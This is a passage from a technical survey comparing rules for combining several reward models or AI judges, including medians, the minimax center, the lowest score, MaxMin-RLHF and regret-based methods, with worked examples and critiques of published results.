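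Typical cases are much better than this. In experiments with locations in the plane, *The wisdom of voters* (2016) found that the total distance at the voting outcome was very close to the minimum. A shortage of good candidates had some effect, but the outcome was still good.

The person farthest from a Condorcet location can be up to twice as far away as the person farthest from the Rawls location. A Condorcet location must lie in the convex hull of the targets, because otherwise everyone would prefer the nearest point of the hull. The smallest ball around the targets, with radius $R$, contains that hull, so nobody is more than $2R$ from a Condorcet location, compared with $R$ for the Rawls location. The 90/10 split reaches the $2R$ limit, because the minority is twice as far from the majority's point as from the midpoint.

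If no Condorcet winner exists, one can choose the point that loses its worst vote by the smallest margin. *How bad can a voting locating be* calls this a Simpson point. Nehring and Puppe note that, when people judge points by straight-line distance, it is the same as the Tukey median, another way to extend the median to several dimensions. When three ratings form a triangle, every point in the triangle loses its worst vote by two to one, so this rule doesn't narrow the choice much.

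### A majority on every quality, and a worse result for everyone

The coordinate-wise median follows the majority on each quality separately, which can leave everyone worse off. In the earlier example with (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), it returns (0,0,0), although (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is 18% closer to each of the three targets.

The loss can be larger with more qualities. Suppose five communities rate an answer on ten qualities, and for each quality a different pair of communities wants a score of 1 while the other three want 0. The median is then 0 on every quality, although each community wanted a 1 on four of them. This result is at a distance of 2 from each community's preferred scores. A score of 0.4 on every quality would be only 1.55 away from each, or 23% closer.

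The other three rules can't fail in this way. If some point were closer to everyone than the one a rule chose, it would have a smaller total distance, sum of squared distances and largest distance, so the rule would not have chosen the original point.

### From "utilitarian" to "egalitarian"

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat the choice of rule as a choice of ethical principle. They return the vector $z$ that minimizes

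$$\Big[\sum_i w_i\sum_k \lvert a_{ik}-z_k\rvert^{p}\Big]^{1/p},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of participant $i$. They call $p=1$ utilitarian, because it maximizes total welfare, and $p=\infty$ egalitarian, because it minimizes the largest disagreement. With equal weights, $p=1$ gives the coordinate-wise median and $p=2$ gives the mean.

The geometric median isn't in this family because it squares the differences within each participant's vector but then adds up the unsquared distances, whereas the family uses the same power for both steps. The Euclidean minimax center isn't in it either, because $p=\infty$ uses the largest difference on any single entry rather than the largest Euclidean distance.

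The label "utilitarian" also depends on an assumption about welfare. $p=1$ maximizes total welfare if people's losses grow in proportion to each difference, but the mean maximizes it if losses grow with the square of the difference.

Their example uses survey data from 34 European countries. They measure each country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness" by the share of people who call religion important. They also record how religious and non-religious people judge divorce and parenting by homosexual couples. The combined preference for religiosity is below. The values for $p=2$ and $p=3$ come from a longer version, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024).

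| $p$ | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

A value above 0.5 means that religiosity comes first. With population weights, the order reverses between $p=2$ and $p=3$. At $p=\infty$ the weights have no effect, and the result is halfway between Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, which together have only about 2% of the population. This rule protects whoever is most extreme, which isn't the same as protecting minorities. The views of minorities within each country were already averaged into that country's value.

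The equal-weight result at $p=1$ is a tie. Seventeen countries are at 0.48 or below and 17 at 0.51 or above, so any value in between is a median. The reported 0.504 puts religiosity first, but the usual midpoint, 0.495, would put permissiveness first.

The egalitarian result isn't unique either. For non-religious people's judgment of divorce, the first version gives 0.234 and the second 0.159. Both are optimal for the published data because the largest disagreement depends only on the most disputed judgment. Lera-Leri and colleagues intended the example to illustrate the method, not to reach conclusions about Europe.

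The longer version adds 795 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. For each of six policy options, the data record which of five values each participant considered relevant. At $p=1$, every entry in the combined table is 0, because no link between a value and an option had majority support. The link between leadership and having the municipality take charge came closest, at 45.2%. At $p=\infty$, every entry is 0.5, because each link had at least one supporter and one opponent. Only the mean preserved the differences in support between links, since its entries are the shares of participants who made each link. Going from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ cut the largest disagreement from 1 to 0.5, but judging by the published shares, the average disagreement rose from about 0.09 to 0.5.

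A follow-up, *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), drops the requirement of a single result. It limits how far each participant will compromise and lets groups form around separate agreements. With 876 participants from the Dutch consultation, the strictest limit produced 45 groups, many with one member, and a moderate limit produced eight. The option of becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group and last in another. For the European countries, a moderate limit produced two groups, one mainly Western and the other mainly Eastern but including Italy and Portugal.

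Participants were generally better off with separate group agreements than with a single agreement at $p=1$ or $p=\infty$. Some of this improvement is expected, because an agreement for a smaller group can stay closer to its members, and a separate agreement for each person would be perfect by this standard. The comparison also favors the new method by measuring dissatisfaction as squared differences, which the new method minimizes and the older ones don't. Still, separate agreements are practical for chatbots, which can answer different users differently, though not for a municipality that needs one energy policy.

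### The case for majority rule and the case against

Overriding a majority means that fewer people outvote more. Majority rule treats everyone alike, and May's theorem (1952) shows that with two options it is the only rule that does so while also treating the options alike and letting any one person's change of mind break a tie. Majority rule also doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel, so nobody gains influence just by using larger numbers.

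But it also ignores real differences in how much people care. Suppose nine communities agree with each other, a tenth disagrees, and their scores are comparable:

| Answer | Each of the nine | The tenth | Median | Mean | Midrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 9.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 9.35 | 8.75 |

The median selects A, although C would score only half a point lower for each of the nine communities and eight points higher for the tenth. The mean and the midrange select C. If C were worth only 9 to each of the nine, its mean would fall to 8.9 and the mean would select A, while the midrange would still select C. Without a compromise such as C, the mean would select A every time, so moving the combined scores a tenth of the way towards a minority doesn't give that minority a tenth of the answers.

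The strongest objection to majority rule is that the same minority can lose every time. If different people are in the minority on different questions, everyone wins fairly often, but a community that disagrees with the same majority on every prompt never wins under a median. Whether a community is in the minority also depends on how many reward models the developer builds for each community, which may not reflect the number of people in it. A median is therefore hard to defend when communities are permanently divided, unless something else protects the minority.

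### Majorities in reward learning

Developers often pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model, without calculating a median or a mean of separate models. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask whether the result respects two basic principles:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone ranks one answer above another, so does the reward model.
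- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does so.

Micha (2025) argues that such principles suit real disagreement better than the usual assumption that people are making noisy estimates of one shared truth.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting linear rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, or with a broad class of similar methods, can violate both principles. Here is a numerical version of their construction, with 60% of people in one group and 40% in the other:

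| Answer | Features | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.02 |
| C | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the fitted reward ranks C higher. The fitted weights are about (0.22, 0.09), and C′ would rank higher only if the second weight were more than twice the first. Such weights would fit the other comparisons worse, and C and C′ are so similar that ranking them correctly improves the fit very little. A linear reward could have matched the majority's ranking exactly, for example with weights (1, 3).

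The theorem assumes fixed features, whereas a neural reward model also learns its features. But more flexible formulas don't necessarily help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy showed the failures persist for polynomial rewards of limited degree. Evenly spread comparisons restore Pareto optimality, but not majority consistency.

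Ge and colleagues also prove that no linear method can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. Their solution uses the Copeland score, the number of other answers that an answer beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward can place there without violating a unanimous preference. The method satisfies both principles when each person's own ranking fits a linear reward. The work is theoretical, and they don't test the method on a language model.

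Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption about people's rankings. They let each answer's reward deviate from the linear formula, then penalize both the deviations and the linear part's mistakes. Only the linear part can score new answers, and on a dataset of real preferences it violated the two principles 16% less often in total than a linear Bradley–Terry model did.

Combining separate linear reward models avoids some of these problems. If every model scores one answer above another, so does any weighted average of the models. The mean, the geometric median and the minimax center of their weights are all such averages, so they preserve unanimous preferences. In the example, models with weights of (1, 3) for the 60% and (−1, 0) for the 40% have a mean of (0.2, 1.8), which ranks C′ above C. To train the separate models, developers need to know which group made each comparison.

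Majority consistency is harder to guarantee, even with separate models. Both medians satisfy it in this example because 60% of the models coincide, but both violate it with the three labelers from the previous section, whose weights on helpfulness and harmlessness were (4,3), (1,0) and (1,3). Two of those labelers prefer the helpful answer, but the coordinate-wise median selects the harmless one, as does the geometric median of their weights, about (1.63, 2.37).

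## What does the minimax center guarantee, and how does it differ from using the lowest score?

Both medians can let a majority overrule everyone else. The minimax center instead comes with a guarantee that covers every model at once.

### The 2R guarantee

Suppose each reward model gives each answer a single score, and the combined score is always within $R$ of every model's score. Then, measured by any one model's scores, the policy that maximizes the combined score is at most $2R$ worse than the best policy for that model.

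To see why, let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average score that model $i$ gives to the answers of policy $\pi$, and let $\bar J(\pi)$ be the average combined score. Let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for model $i$ and $\bar\pi$ the best policy for the combined reward. Then

$$J_i(\pi_i)-J_i(\bar\pi)=\underbrace{J_i(\pi_i)-\bar J(\pi_i)}_{\le R}+\underbrace{\bar J(\pi_i)-\bar J(\bar\pi)}_{\le 0}+\underbrace{\bar J(\bar\pi)-J_i(\bar\pi)}_{\le R}\le 2R.$$

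The middle term can't be positive because $\bar\pi$ is the best policy for the combined reward. The argument also works with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, since the penalty cancels in the first and last terms.

The midrange of each answer's scores makes $R$ as small as possible. Suppose the models disagree most about an answer that they score 0, 2, 2, 2 and 10. The farthest score is 5 from the midrange, 6.8 from the mean and 8 from the median. If no other answer produces larger distances, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 10 with the midrange, 13.6 with the mean and 16 with the median. The midrange is half the range from the farthest score, and any other result between the lowest and highest scores is at most the full range from it, so using the midrange instead of another such rule can at most halve the bound on the loss.

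A small guaranteed loss isn't the same as a small actual loss. Take two models and three answers:

| Answer | First model | Second model | Midrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Here $R$ is 5. The midrange puts A and B ahead of C. But A scores 10 points below the second model's top score, the full $2R$, while C scores only 5.1 points below each model's top score.

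The guarantee is attractive when every model is credible, because the policy scores within $2R$ of the best policy under whichever model turns out to be right. The same holds if the true reward is a weighted average of the models, since that average is also within $R$ of the combined score.

If one model may be broken, the guarantee can become useless. Suppose the broken model gives a garbled summary 100 points and the sound models give it 0. $R$ is then at least 50, so the guarantee allows a loss of 100 points, which is far too loose when each sound model's own scores differ by only two or three. The broken model also pulls the center towards its own scores, as the section on faulty models showed. Offsets inflate $R$ too, so developers should remove them first.

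### When the data don't determine the reward

The set can contain all the reward functions that fit the available data, not just the models in an ensemble. Most algorithms return an arbitrary one of these functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the output whose worst-case loss over the set is smallest. If the output is a reward function, it is the set's Chebyshev center.

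They illustrate this with a small simulated road with three kinds of objects. The task is to estimate how much a person with hidden preferences would favor one way of driving over another. Six pieces of feedback left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The midrange, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39, so the midrange was off by 0.19.

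When the loss is an ordinary distance, the center can at most halve the worst error. If two admissible rewards are a distance $D$ apart, any output is at least $D/2$ from one of them. Under Euclidean distance, the center always reduces the worst error by between 29% and 50%.

The gain can be much larger when the loss measures how much true reward a policy would give up by optimizing the chosen reward. Suppose the data show only that A is one of the best answers to a prompt. A reward function that scores every answer equally fits those data, but a policy trained on it might give any answer. If the reward function instead puts A alone at the top, a policy that optimizes it gives A and loses nothing, whichever admissible reward is the true one.

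Lazzati and Metelli also show that the center can lie outside the set of admissible rewards. One of their examples has four rewards for three answers: (1,1,1), (−1,1,1), (1,−1,1) and (1,1,−1). The admissible set contains these four and all their weighted averages. Each answer's scores run from −1 to 1, so the center, which takes the midrange for each answer, is (0,0,0). But every admissible reward's scores add up to at least 1, so (0,0,0) isn't admissible.

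The Euclidean minimax center would stay inside the set, as shown earlier, but the $2R$ guarantee requires measuring distance by the largest difference on any single answer. Leaving the set can help, though Lazzati and Metelli find their result counterintuitive because researchers have always looked for a reward inside it. In the example with A, B and C, no weighted average of the two models puts C first, because either A or B always gets at least 5. A reward that puts C first cuts the largest loss from 10 to 5.1. Unlike the midrange, a center chosen by how much the policy would lose gives such a reward.

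Even when the midrange falls outside the set, it preserves any preference that all the models share. If every model scores one answer above another, that answer has both a higher maximum and a higher minimum, so its midrange is also higher.

### The lowest score penalizes disagreement

Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward. People sometimes confuse it with the minimax center, because both involve a worst case. For a single answer, the two are related by

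$$\min_i r_i=\underbrace{\frac{\max_i r_i+\min_i r_i}{2}}_{\text{midrange}}-\underbrace{\frac{\max_i r_i-\min_i r_i}{2}}_{\text{half the spread}}.$$

The lowest score therefore equals the midrange minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four models score a garbled summary 0 and a fifth scores it 10, while all five score a plain summary 4. The garbled summary ranks above the plain one by midrange (5 to 4) but below it by lowest score (0 to 4).

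Using the lowest score protects against a model that overrates an answer, but not against one that underrates it. If four models give an excellent summary 6 points and a broken model gives it −10, its lowest score is −10, and it loses to a mediocre summary that all five score 1. Protection against overrating is more useful for limiting overoptimization, because optimization selects for overrated answers. But the lowest score is a poor choice for an ensemble in which one model underrates a whole class of good answers, such as long ones.

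The two rules also give different guarantees. If one of the models is right, a policy's true average reward is at least its average lowest score, so worst-case optimization raises a lower bound on the true reward. That bound can be high even when a much better policy was available. The minimax center instead limits how far the policy falls short of the best one.

The minimum, like the median, can change when a constant is added to one model's rewards, so *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centers each model's rewards for each prompt before taking the minimum. It applies this idea to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and computes the reward from the policy's probabilities.

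### Four criteria that choose differently

Two further criteria also involve a worst case. One maximizes the average score of the worst-off model or group. The other, minimax regret, minimizes the largest loss that any model sees compared with its own favorite policy. In symbols, the four criteria are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimax center:} &\quad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\tfrac12(\max_i r_i+\min_i r_i)\big] \\
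\text{lowest score:} &\quad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\min_i r_i\big] \\
\text{worst-off value:} &\quad \max_\pi\; \min_i\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] \\
\text{minimax regret:} &\quad \min_\pi\; \max_i\; \big(J_i(\pi_i)-J_i(\pi)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Take one prompt, two answers and three models, with no penalty for drift:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 2 |
| Second model | 0 | 4 |
| Third model | 3 | 1 |
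| Midrange | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 |

A policy can give either answer every time or mix them. Each criterion leads to a different policy:

| Criterion | How often the policy gives A | Average score from the worst-off model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax center | always | 0 | 4 |
| Lowest score | never | 1 | 8 |
| Worst-off value | half the time | 2 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | two thirds of the time | 1.33 | 2.67 |

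The midrange favors A because of the first model's 10, and the lowest score favors B because of the second model's 0. Mixing the answers half and half gives both the second and the third model an average of 2, and any other mixture lowers one of those averages. Minimax regret uses the difference between each model's scores for the two answers. The first model scores A 8 points higher than B, and the second scores B 4 points higher than A, so the minimax-regret policy gives A twice as often as B.

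Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes no model's preferences, but it switches the midrange's choice to B and the lowest score's choice to A. The criterion based on the worst-off value also gives A every time. Only minimax regret stays the same, because it depends only on differences between a model's own scores. This is a strong argument for regret when the models come from Bradley–Terry training and have arbitrary offsets. Regret still depends on scale, so a model with scores on a larger scale has more influence on the choice.

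With several prompts, the lowest score and the worst-off value can differ even without mixing answers for any one prompt. Suppose that on every prompt, two groups score answer A at 10 and 0, B at 0 and 10, and a bland answer C at 3 and 3. Maximizing the lowest score selects C every time, so each group averages 3. A policy that gives A to half the prompts and B to the other half gives each group an average of 5. Protecting the worst-off group on each answer can therefore leave every group worse off overall.

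### Regret instead of value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare worst-case value and worst-case regret for a single reward model. They assume that the true scores for a prompt differ from the model's scores by at most a fixed total.

For example, suppose the model scores two answers 3 and 2, and its errors across both answers may total up to 2 points. The error that hurts a policy's value most lowers the score of the answer the policy gives most often. The policy with the highest worst-case value therefore gives each answer half the time, even though one scored higher. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly, minimizing worst-case regret provably never gives a lower true average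 reward than maximizing worst-case value.

They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and tracked its score on a separate "gold" reward model. During training, the gold reward rose by at most 1.43 with their full regret method, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO and 0.79 with worst-case value. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, well above worst-case value but below GRPO. Because they used the gold model to tune the settings, the full method's lead over GRPO is less certain than the poor result for worst-case value.

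### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the lowest-score criterion to groups of people. It first sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting each model on its group. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

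The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small and old language model, to write movie reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. With a single reward model, the reviews became positive but stayed long, while with MaxMin-RLHF they became both positive and short. This is an easy case, because a review can please both groups at once.

The second experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 to simulate annotators with opposing tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, that fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%.

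Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's, judging by each group's tastes. These are the average win rates over three pairs of groups:

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The second group gained 12 points over the ten-to-one baseline, but MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned its reward models from equal groups. Compared with a single reward model trained on equal groups, the gain is about 4 points. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so a 4-point gain could easily be due to chance.

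A real minority usually supplies less data as well. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities that supplied 1% to 20% of the data. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share shrank, and the minority came close to parity with the majority only at about 20%.

The cause is estimation error. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model only from that group's comparisons, and the error shrinks as one over the square root of their number. A 1% minority has a twentieth of the data of a 20% minority, so its error is about 4.5 times as large. Training then optimizes the policy for a poor estimate of what the minority wants, so the method protects a minority only when there is enough data to estimate its preferences well.

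Their remedy is to learn a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons, and then only a few weights on those features for each group. Learning a few weights takes far less data than learning a whole reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. They also state a bound in which a group's error depends only on the total number of comparisons. That can't hold for a group that supplied none, since nothing would determine its weights.

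It is also hard to determine which group is worst off, because each group's reward has its own arbitrary offset. The linear formula for the reward removes the offsets by making an assumption about the groups, since the offsets can't be inferred from the comparisons. In the three-model example, adding a constant to one model's scores changed which model was worst off. MaxMin-RLHF can also be manipulated, as described earlier.

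### One formula from the lowest score to the mean

Developers don't have to choose between the mean and the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from one exponential average:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

We can derive this formula by imagining an adversary who chooses the models' weights to minimize the weighted average score plus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones. The minimum is $\tilde r$, and the adversary reaches it by weighting each model in proportion to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and $\tilde r$ is close to the mean, but with no penalty all the weight goes to the lowest score.

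If the possible rewards for an answer follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is a rule that Coste and colleagues had already tried, under the name uncertainty-weighted optimization. For the scores 0, 2, 2, 2 and 10, the two versions give:

| $\beta$ | Exponential average | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
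|---|---|---|
| very large | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 1.27 | −4.4 |
| close to 0 | 0 | no lower limit |

At $\beta=1$, the variance version gives −4.4 although no model scored the answer below 0. The high score of 10 causes this, because variance treats unusually high and low scores alike. Hahami and colleagues note this failure at small $\beta$ but still recommend the variance version as the default, because an ensemble of five is too small to estimate finer features of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. They suggest setting $\beta$ equal to the strength of the penalty for drift, mainly for simplicity. The paper is purely theoretical, so whether this choice works well in training is an open question.

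Neither median belongs to this family. One very low score can pull the exponential average down without limit, whereas a median stays bounded as long as fewer than half the scores are faulty. Very high scores have little effect on the exponential average. With five models, even an infinite score puts it at most $0.22\beta$ above the exponential average of the other four. Like the lowest score, the family therefore protects against overrating but not underrating, while a median protects against both. Hahami and colleagues suggest rules based on quantiles for heavy-tailed errors, and the median is a quantile.

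The midrange isn't in the family either. Reversing both minus signs gives an optimistic version that runs from the mean up to the highest score. The midrange is halfway between the two ends of the combined family, the lowest and highest scores.

### Minimum, maximum, average and adaptive weights

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* uses the extended formula to combine people's scores. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested the formula's two extremes, which are the average and an adaptive version that gives more weight to groups the policy has served badly so far.

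They trained a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters on international opinion surveys, treating each country as a group. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers to a survey question by popularity. Each country's own small model scored the ranking, and a central server combined the scores without seeing the country's data. The reward was the share of positions that matched the country's ranking, with more weight on the top ones:

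| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

In Srewa and colleagues' table, plain averaging did best for the worst-served country and taking the minimum did worst. They nevertheless conclude that the adaptive rule protects the worst-served group best. Their text gives 0.61 as that rule's worst-group score, but the table lists 0.61 as the average over countries.

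The differences are small, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs, so the order could easily change. The poor result for the minimum is still plausible, because the minimum scores each answer by its least satisfied country, which need not be the country with the lowest average. The adaptive rule also switches to plain averaging whenever the countries' scores are similar enough. By the study's fairness index they usually were, so the adaptive rule may have been identical to averaging for much of the training.

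## Do medians score more accurately than the mean on panels of AI judges?

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers by following written instructions. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones and combining their scores by voting or averaging. Acharya and colleagues tested whether medians would do better, in the most direct comparison so far of the mean, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median.

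Like a reward-model ensemble, a panel of AI judges has several imperfect models score the same answer. But judges usually get their task from a prompt rather than from training on comparisons. They also share a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4, so their scores don't have the arbitrary offsets of Bradley–Terry models, although some judges are stricter than others. Judges write their scores as text, so they can fail by refusing to answer or by writing something the software can't read.

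### The experiment

Acharya and colleagues collected ratings from 13 open-weight judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Items | What the judges score | Source of the reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer 2 | 1,000 | five qualities, from 0 to 4 | human annotators |
| HelpSteer 3 | 100 | preference between two answers, from −4 to 4 | human comparisons |
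| UltraFeedback | 1,000 | four qualities, from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 |

They formed four panels of three judges each. To imitate failures, they replaced a share of the individual ratings, from 0% to 50%, with one of four kinds of corrupted rating:

- **Out-of-range scores:** the true score plus 10, plus random noise from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces enormous values.
- **Random extremes:** the top or the bottom of the scale, chosen at random for each quality.
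- **Zeros:** the rating that the software records when it can't read a judge's output.
- **Inverted scores:** the true scores reflected on the scale, so that 3 out of 4 becomes 1.

They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the reference scores.

| Corruption | Geometric median compared with the mean | Coordinate-wise median |
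|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range scores | error about 10 to 540 times lower | similar to the geometric median |
| Random extremes | error about 19% lower for one panel at 30% corruption | less accurate than the geometric median |
| Zeros or inverted scores | errors within 0.3 points of each other | similar to the geometric median |
| None | error up to 6.4% higher, typically 0.9% | |

HelpSteer 3 can't separate the two medians, because they are identical when there is only one score per item.

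The result that Acharya and colleagues emphasize most comes from HelpSteer 2 with 30% random extremes. Under the geometric median, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion. But a single judge has no other ratings to offset a corrupted one, and even the mean of the small panel had a lower error, about 1.45. Using a panel therefore accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.37 improvement, and replacing the mean with the geometric median accounts for about 0.27.

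### What would a range check leave?

The 540-fold difference comes from HelpSteer 2 with 40% of scores out of range, where the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2. Both methods are useless here, because the scale runs from 0 to 4 and always answering 2 would never be off by more than 2. The geometric median did badly because, at this rate, at least two of the three judges give out-of-range scores on 35% of the items.

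The ratio is also unstable. A Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so a few huge values determine the mean's error. A rough calculation for this set-up gives a typical error of a few hundred, so another random seed could easily have produced a much smaller ratio.

A simple range check would remove nearly all of this corruption. On HelpSteer 2, the corrupted score is the true score plus $10+8T$, where $T$ is a standard Cauchy variable. If the true score is 2, the corrupted score falls between 0 and 4 only about 6% of the time. Each rating contains five scores, so only about one corrupted rating in a million would pass the check on all five. The mean of the remaining ratings would be almost as accurate as on clean data, except on the 6% of items where all three judges had failed.

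Software could instead move each impossible score to the nearest end of the scale. For a true score of 2, about 75% of the corrupted scores would become 4 and 19% would become 0. That resembles the corruption with random extremes, where the geometric median's advantage was 19% rather than 540-fold.

*VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine AI judges, already uses a range check. It excludes any item for which a judge's score is missing, unreadable or out of range. In the roughly 28,000 uncorrupted ratings that Acharya and colleagues released, the only impossible scores were slightly negative, down to −1. Corruption can bias the mean without limit only if the scores have no limit. If 3.4% of ratings are corrupted and every score is between 0 and 4, the mean's average bias can't exceed 0.14 points.

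### The judge who answers (0,5)

Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median to the coordinate-wise median, based on an example with two qualities scored from 0 to 5. The true rating is (2.5, 2.5), and a faulty judge gives (0, 5). They argue that the coordinate-wise median does not detect the fault because each score is plausible by itself, while the geometric median gives the faulty rating less weight because it is far from the others.

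The example doesn't support this. If three competent judges all give (2.5, 2.5), they are a majority of the four, and both medians return exactly that rating. Suppose instead that they differ slightly and give (2.4, 2.5), (2.6, 2.4) and (2.5, 2.6):

| Rule | Combined rating | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.875, 3.125) | 0.88 |
| Geometric median | (2.45, 2.55) | 0.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2.45, 2.55) | 0.07 |

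Only the exactness of the tie is a coincidence. With competent ratings of (2.3, 2.4), (2.6, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.7), the distances are still close, at 0.143 for the geometric median and 0.141 for the coordinate-wise median. The coordinate-wise median resists outliers without having to identify them, because it doesn't depend on how far away a score is.

### When two of the three judges fail

The geometric median did beat the coordinate-wise median under random extremes, so something else must explain its lead. The likeliest cause is the items on which two of the three judges failed. Suppose the true rating is 2 on all five qualities of HelpSteer 2, a sound judge gives exactly that, and the other two give (4,4,4,0,0) and (4,0,0,4,0):

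| Rule | Combined rating | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3.33, 2, 2, 2, 0.67) | 1.89 |
| Geometric median | (2.59, 2, 2, 2, 1.41) | 0.83 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (4, 2, 2, 2, 0) | 2.83 |

The faulty judges agree on the first and last qualities, so they outvote the sound judge there. Because they disagree on the other three, they pull the geometric median in quite different directions, which weakens their combined effect. Over all possible pairs of random extremes, the root-mean-square error per quality is 0.79 for the geometric median, 0.94 for the mean and 1.41 for the coordinate-wise median.

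At 30% corruption, exactly two of the three judges fail on 19% of the items. Acharya and colleagues don't break down their results by the number of failures, so it is uncertain how much of the lead comes from these items. The geometric median also has a smaller advantage when one judge fails, because the coordinate-wise median then takes whichever sound score is closer to the faulty extreme, while the geometric median partly averages the two sound ratings.

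With three judges, either median is guaranteed to withstand only one failure. The geometric median withstands two here only because the judges fail in different ways. If the two failing judges both returned zeros, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians would also be zero.

### Zeros and inverted scores

Acharya and colleagues attribute the small differences under zeros and inverted scores to corruption that preserves the mean. That would require the corrupted scores to average out to the true ones, which zeros generally don't because they are at the bottom of the scale.

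A better explanation is that a median helps when one judge fails but hurts when two fail. Suppose sound judges are exactly right, every failed judge is off by the same amount $D$, and each judge fails independently with probability $r$. With three judges, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{mean: } D^2\Big(r^2+\frac{r(1-r)}{3}\Big),\qquad \text{median: } D^2\big(3r^2-2r^3\big).$$

The mean and the median are equally accurate at a failure rate of $r=1/6$. Below that rate, the median is more accurate because it removes single failures completely. Above it, the mean is more accurate because two failures move it only two thirds of the way to the wrong score. At 30%, the mean's root-mean-square error is $0.40D$ and the median's is $0.46D$. The experiment's range of 0% to 50% therefore includes rates that favor each rule.

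### How often do judges really fail?

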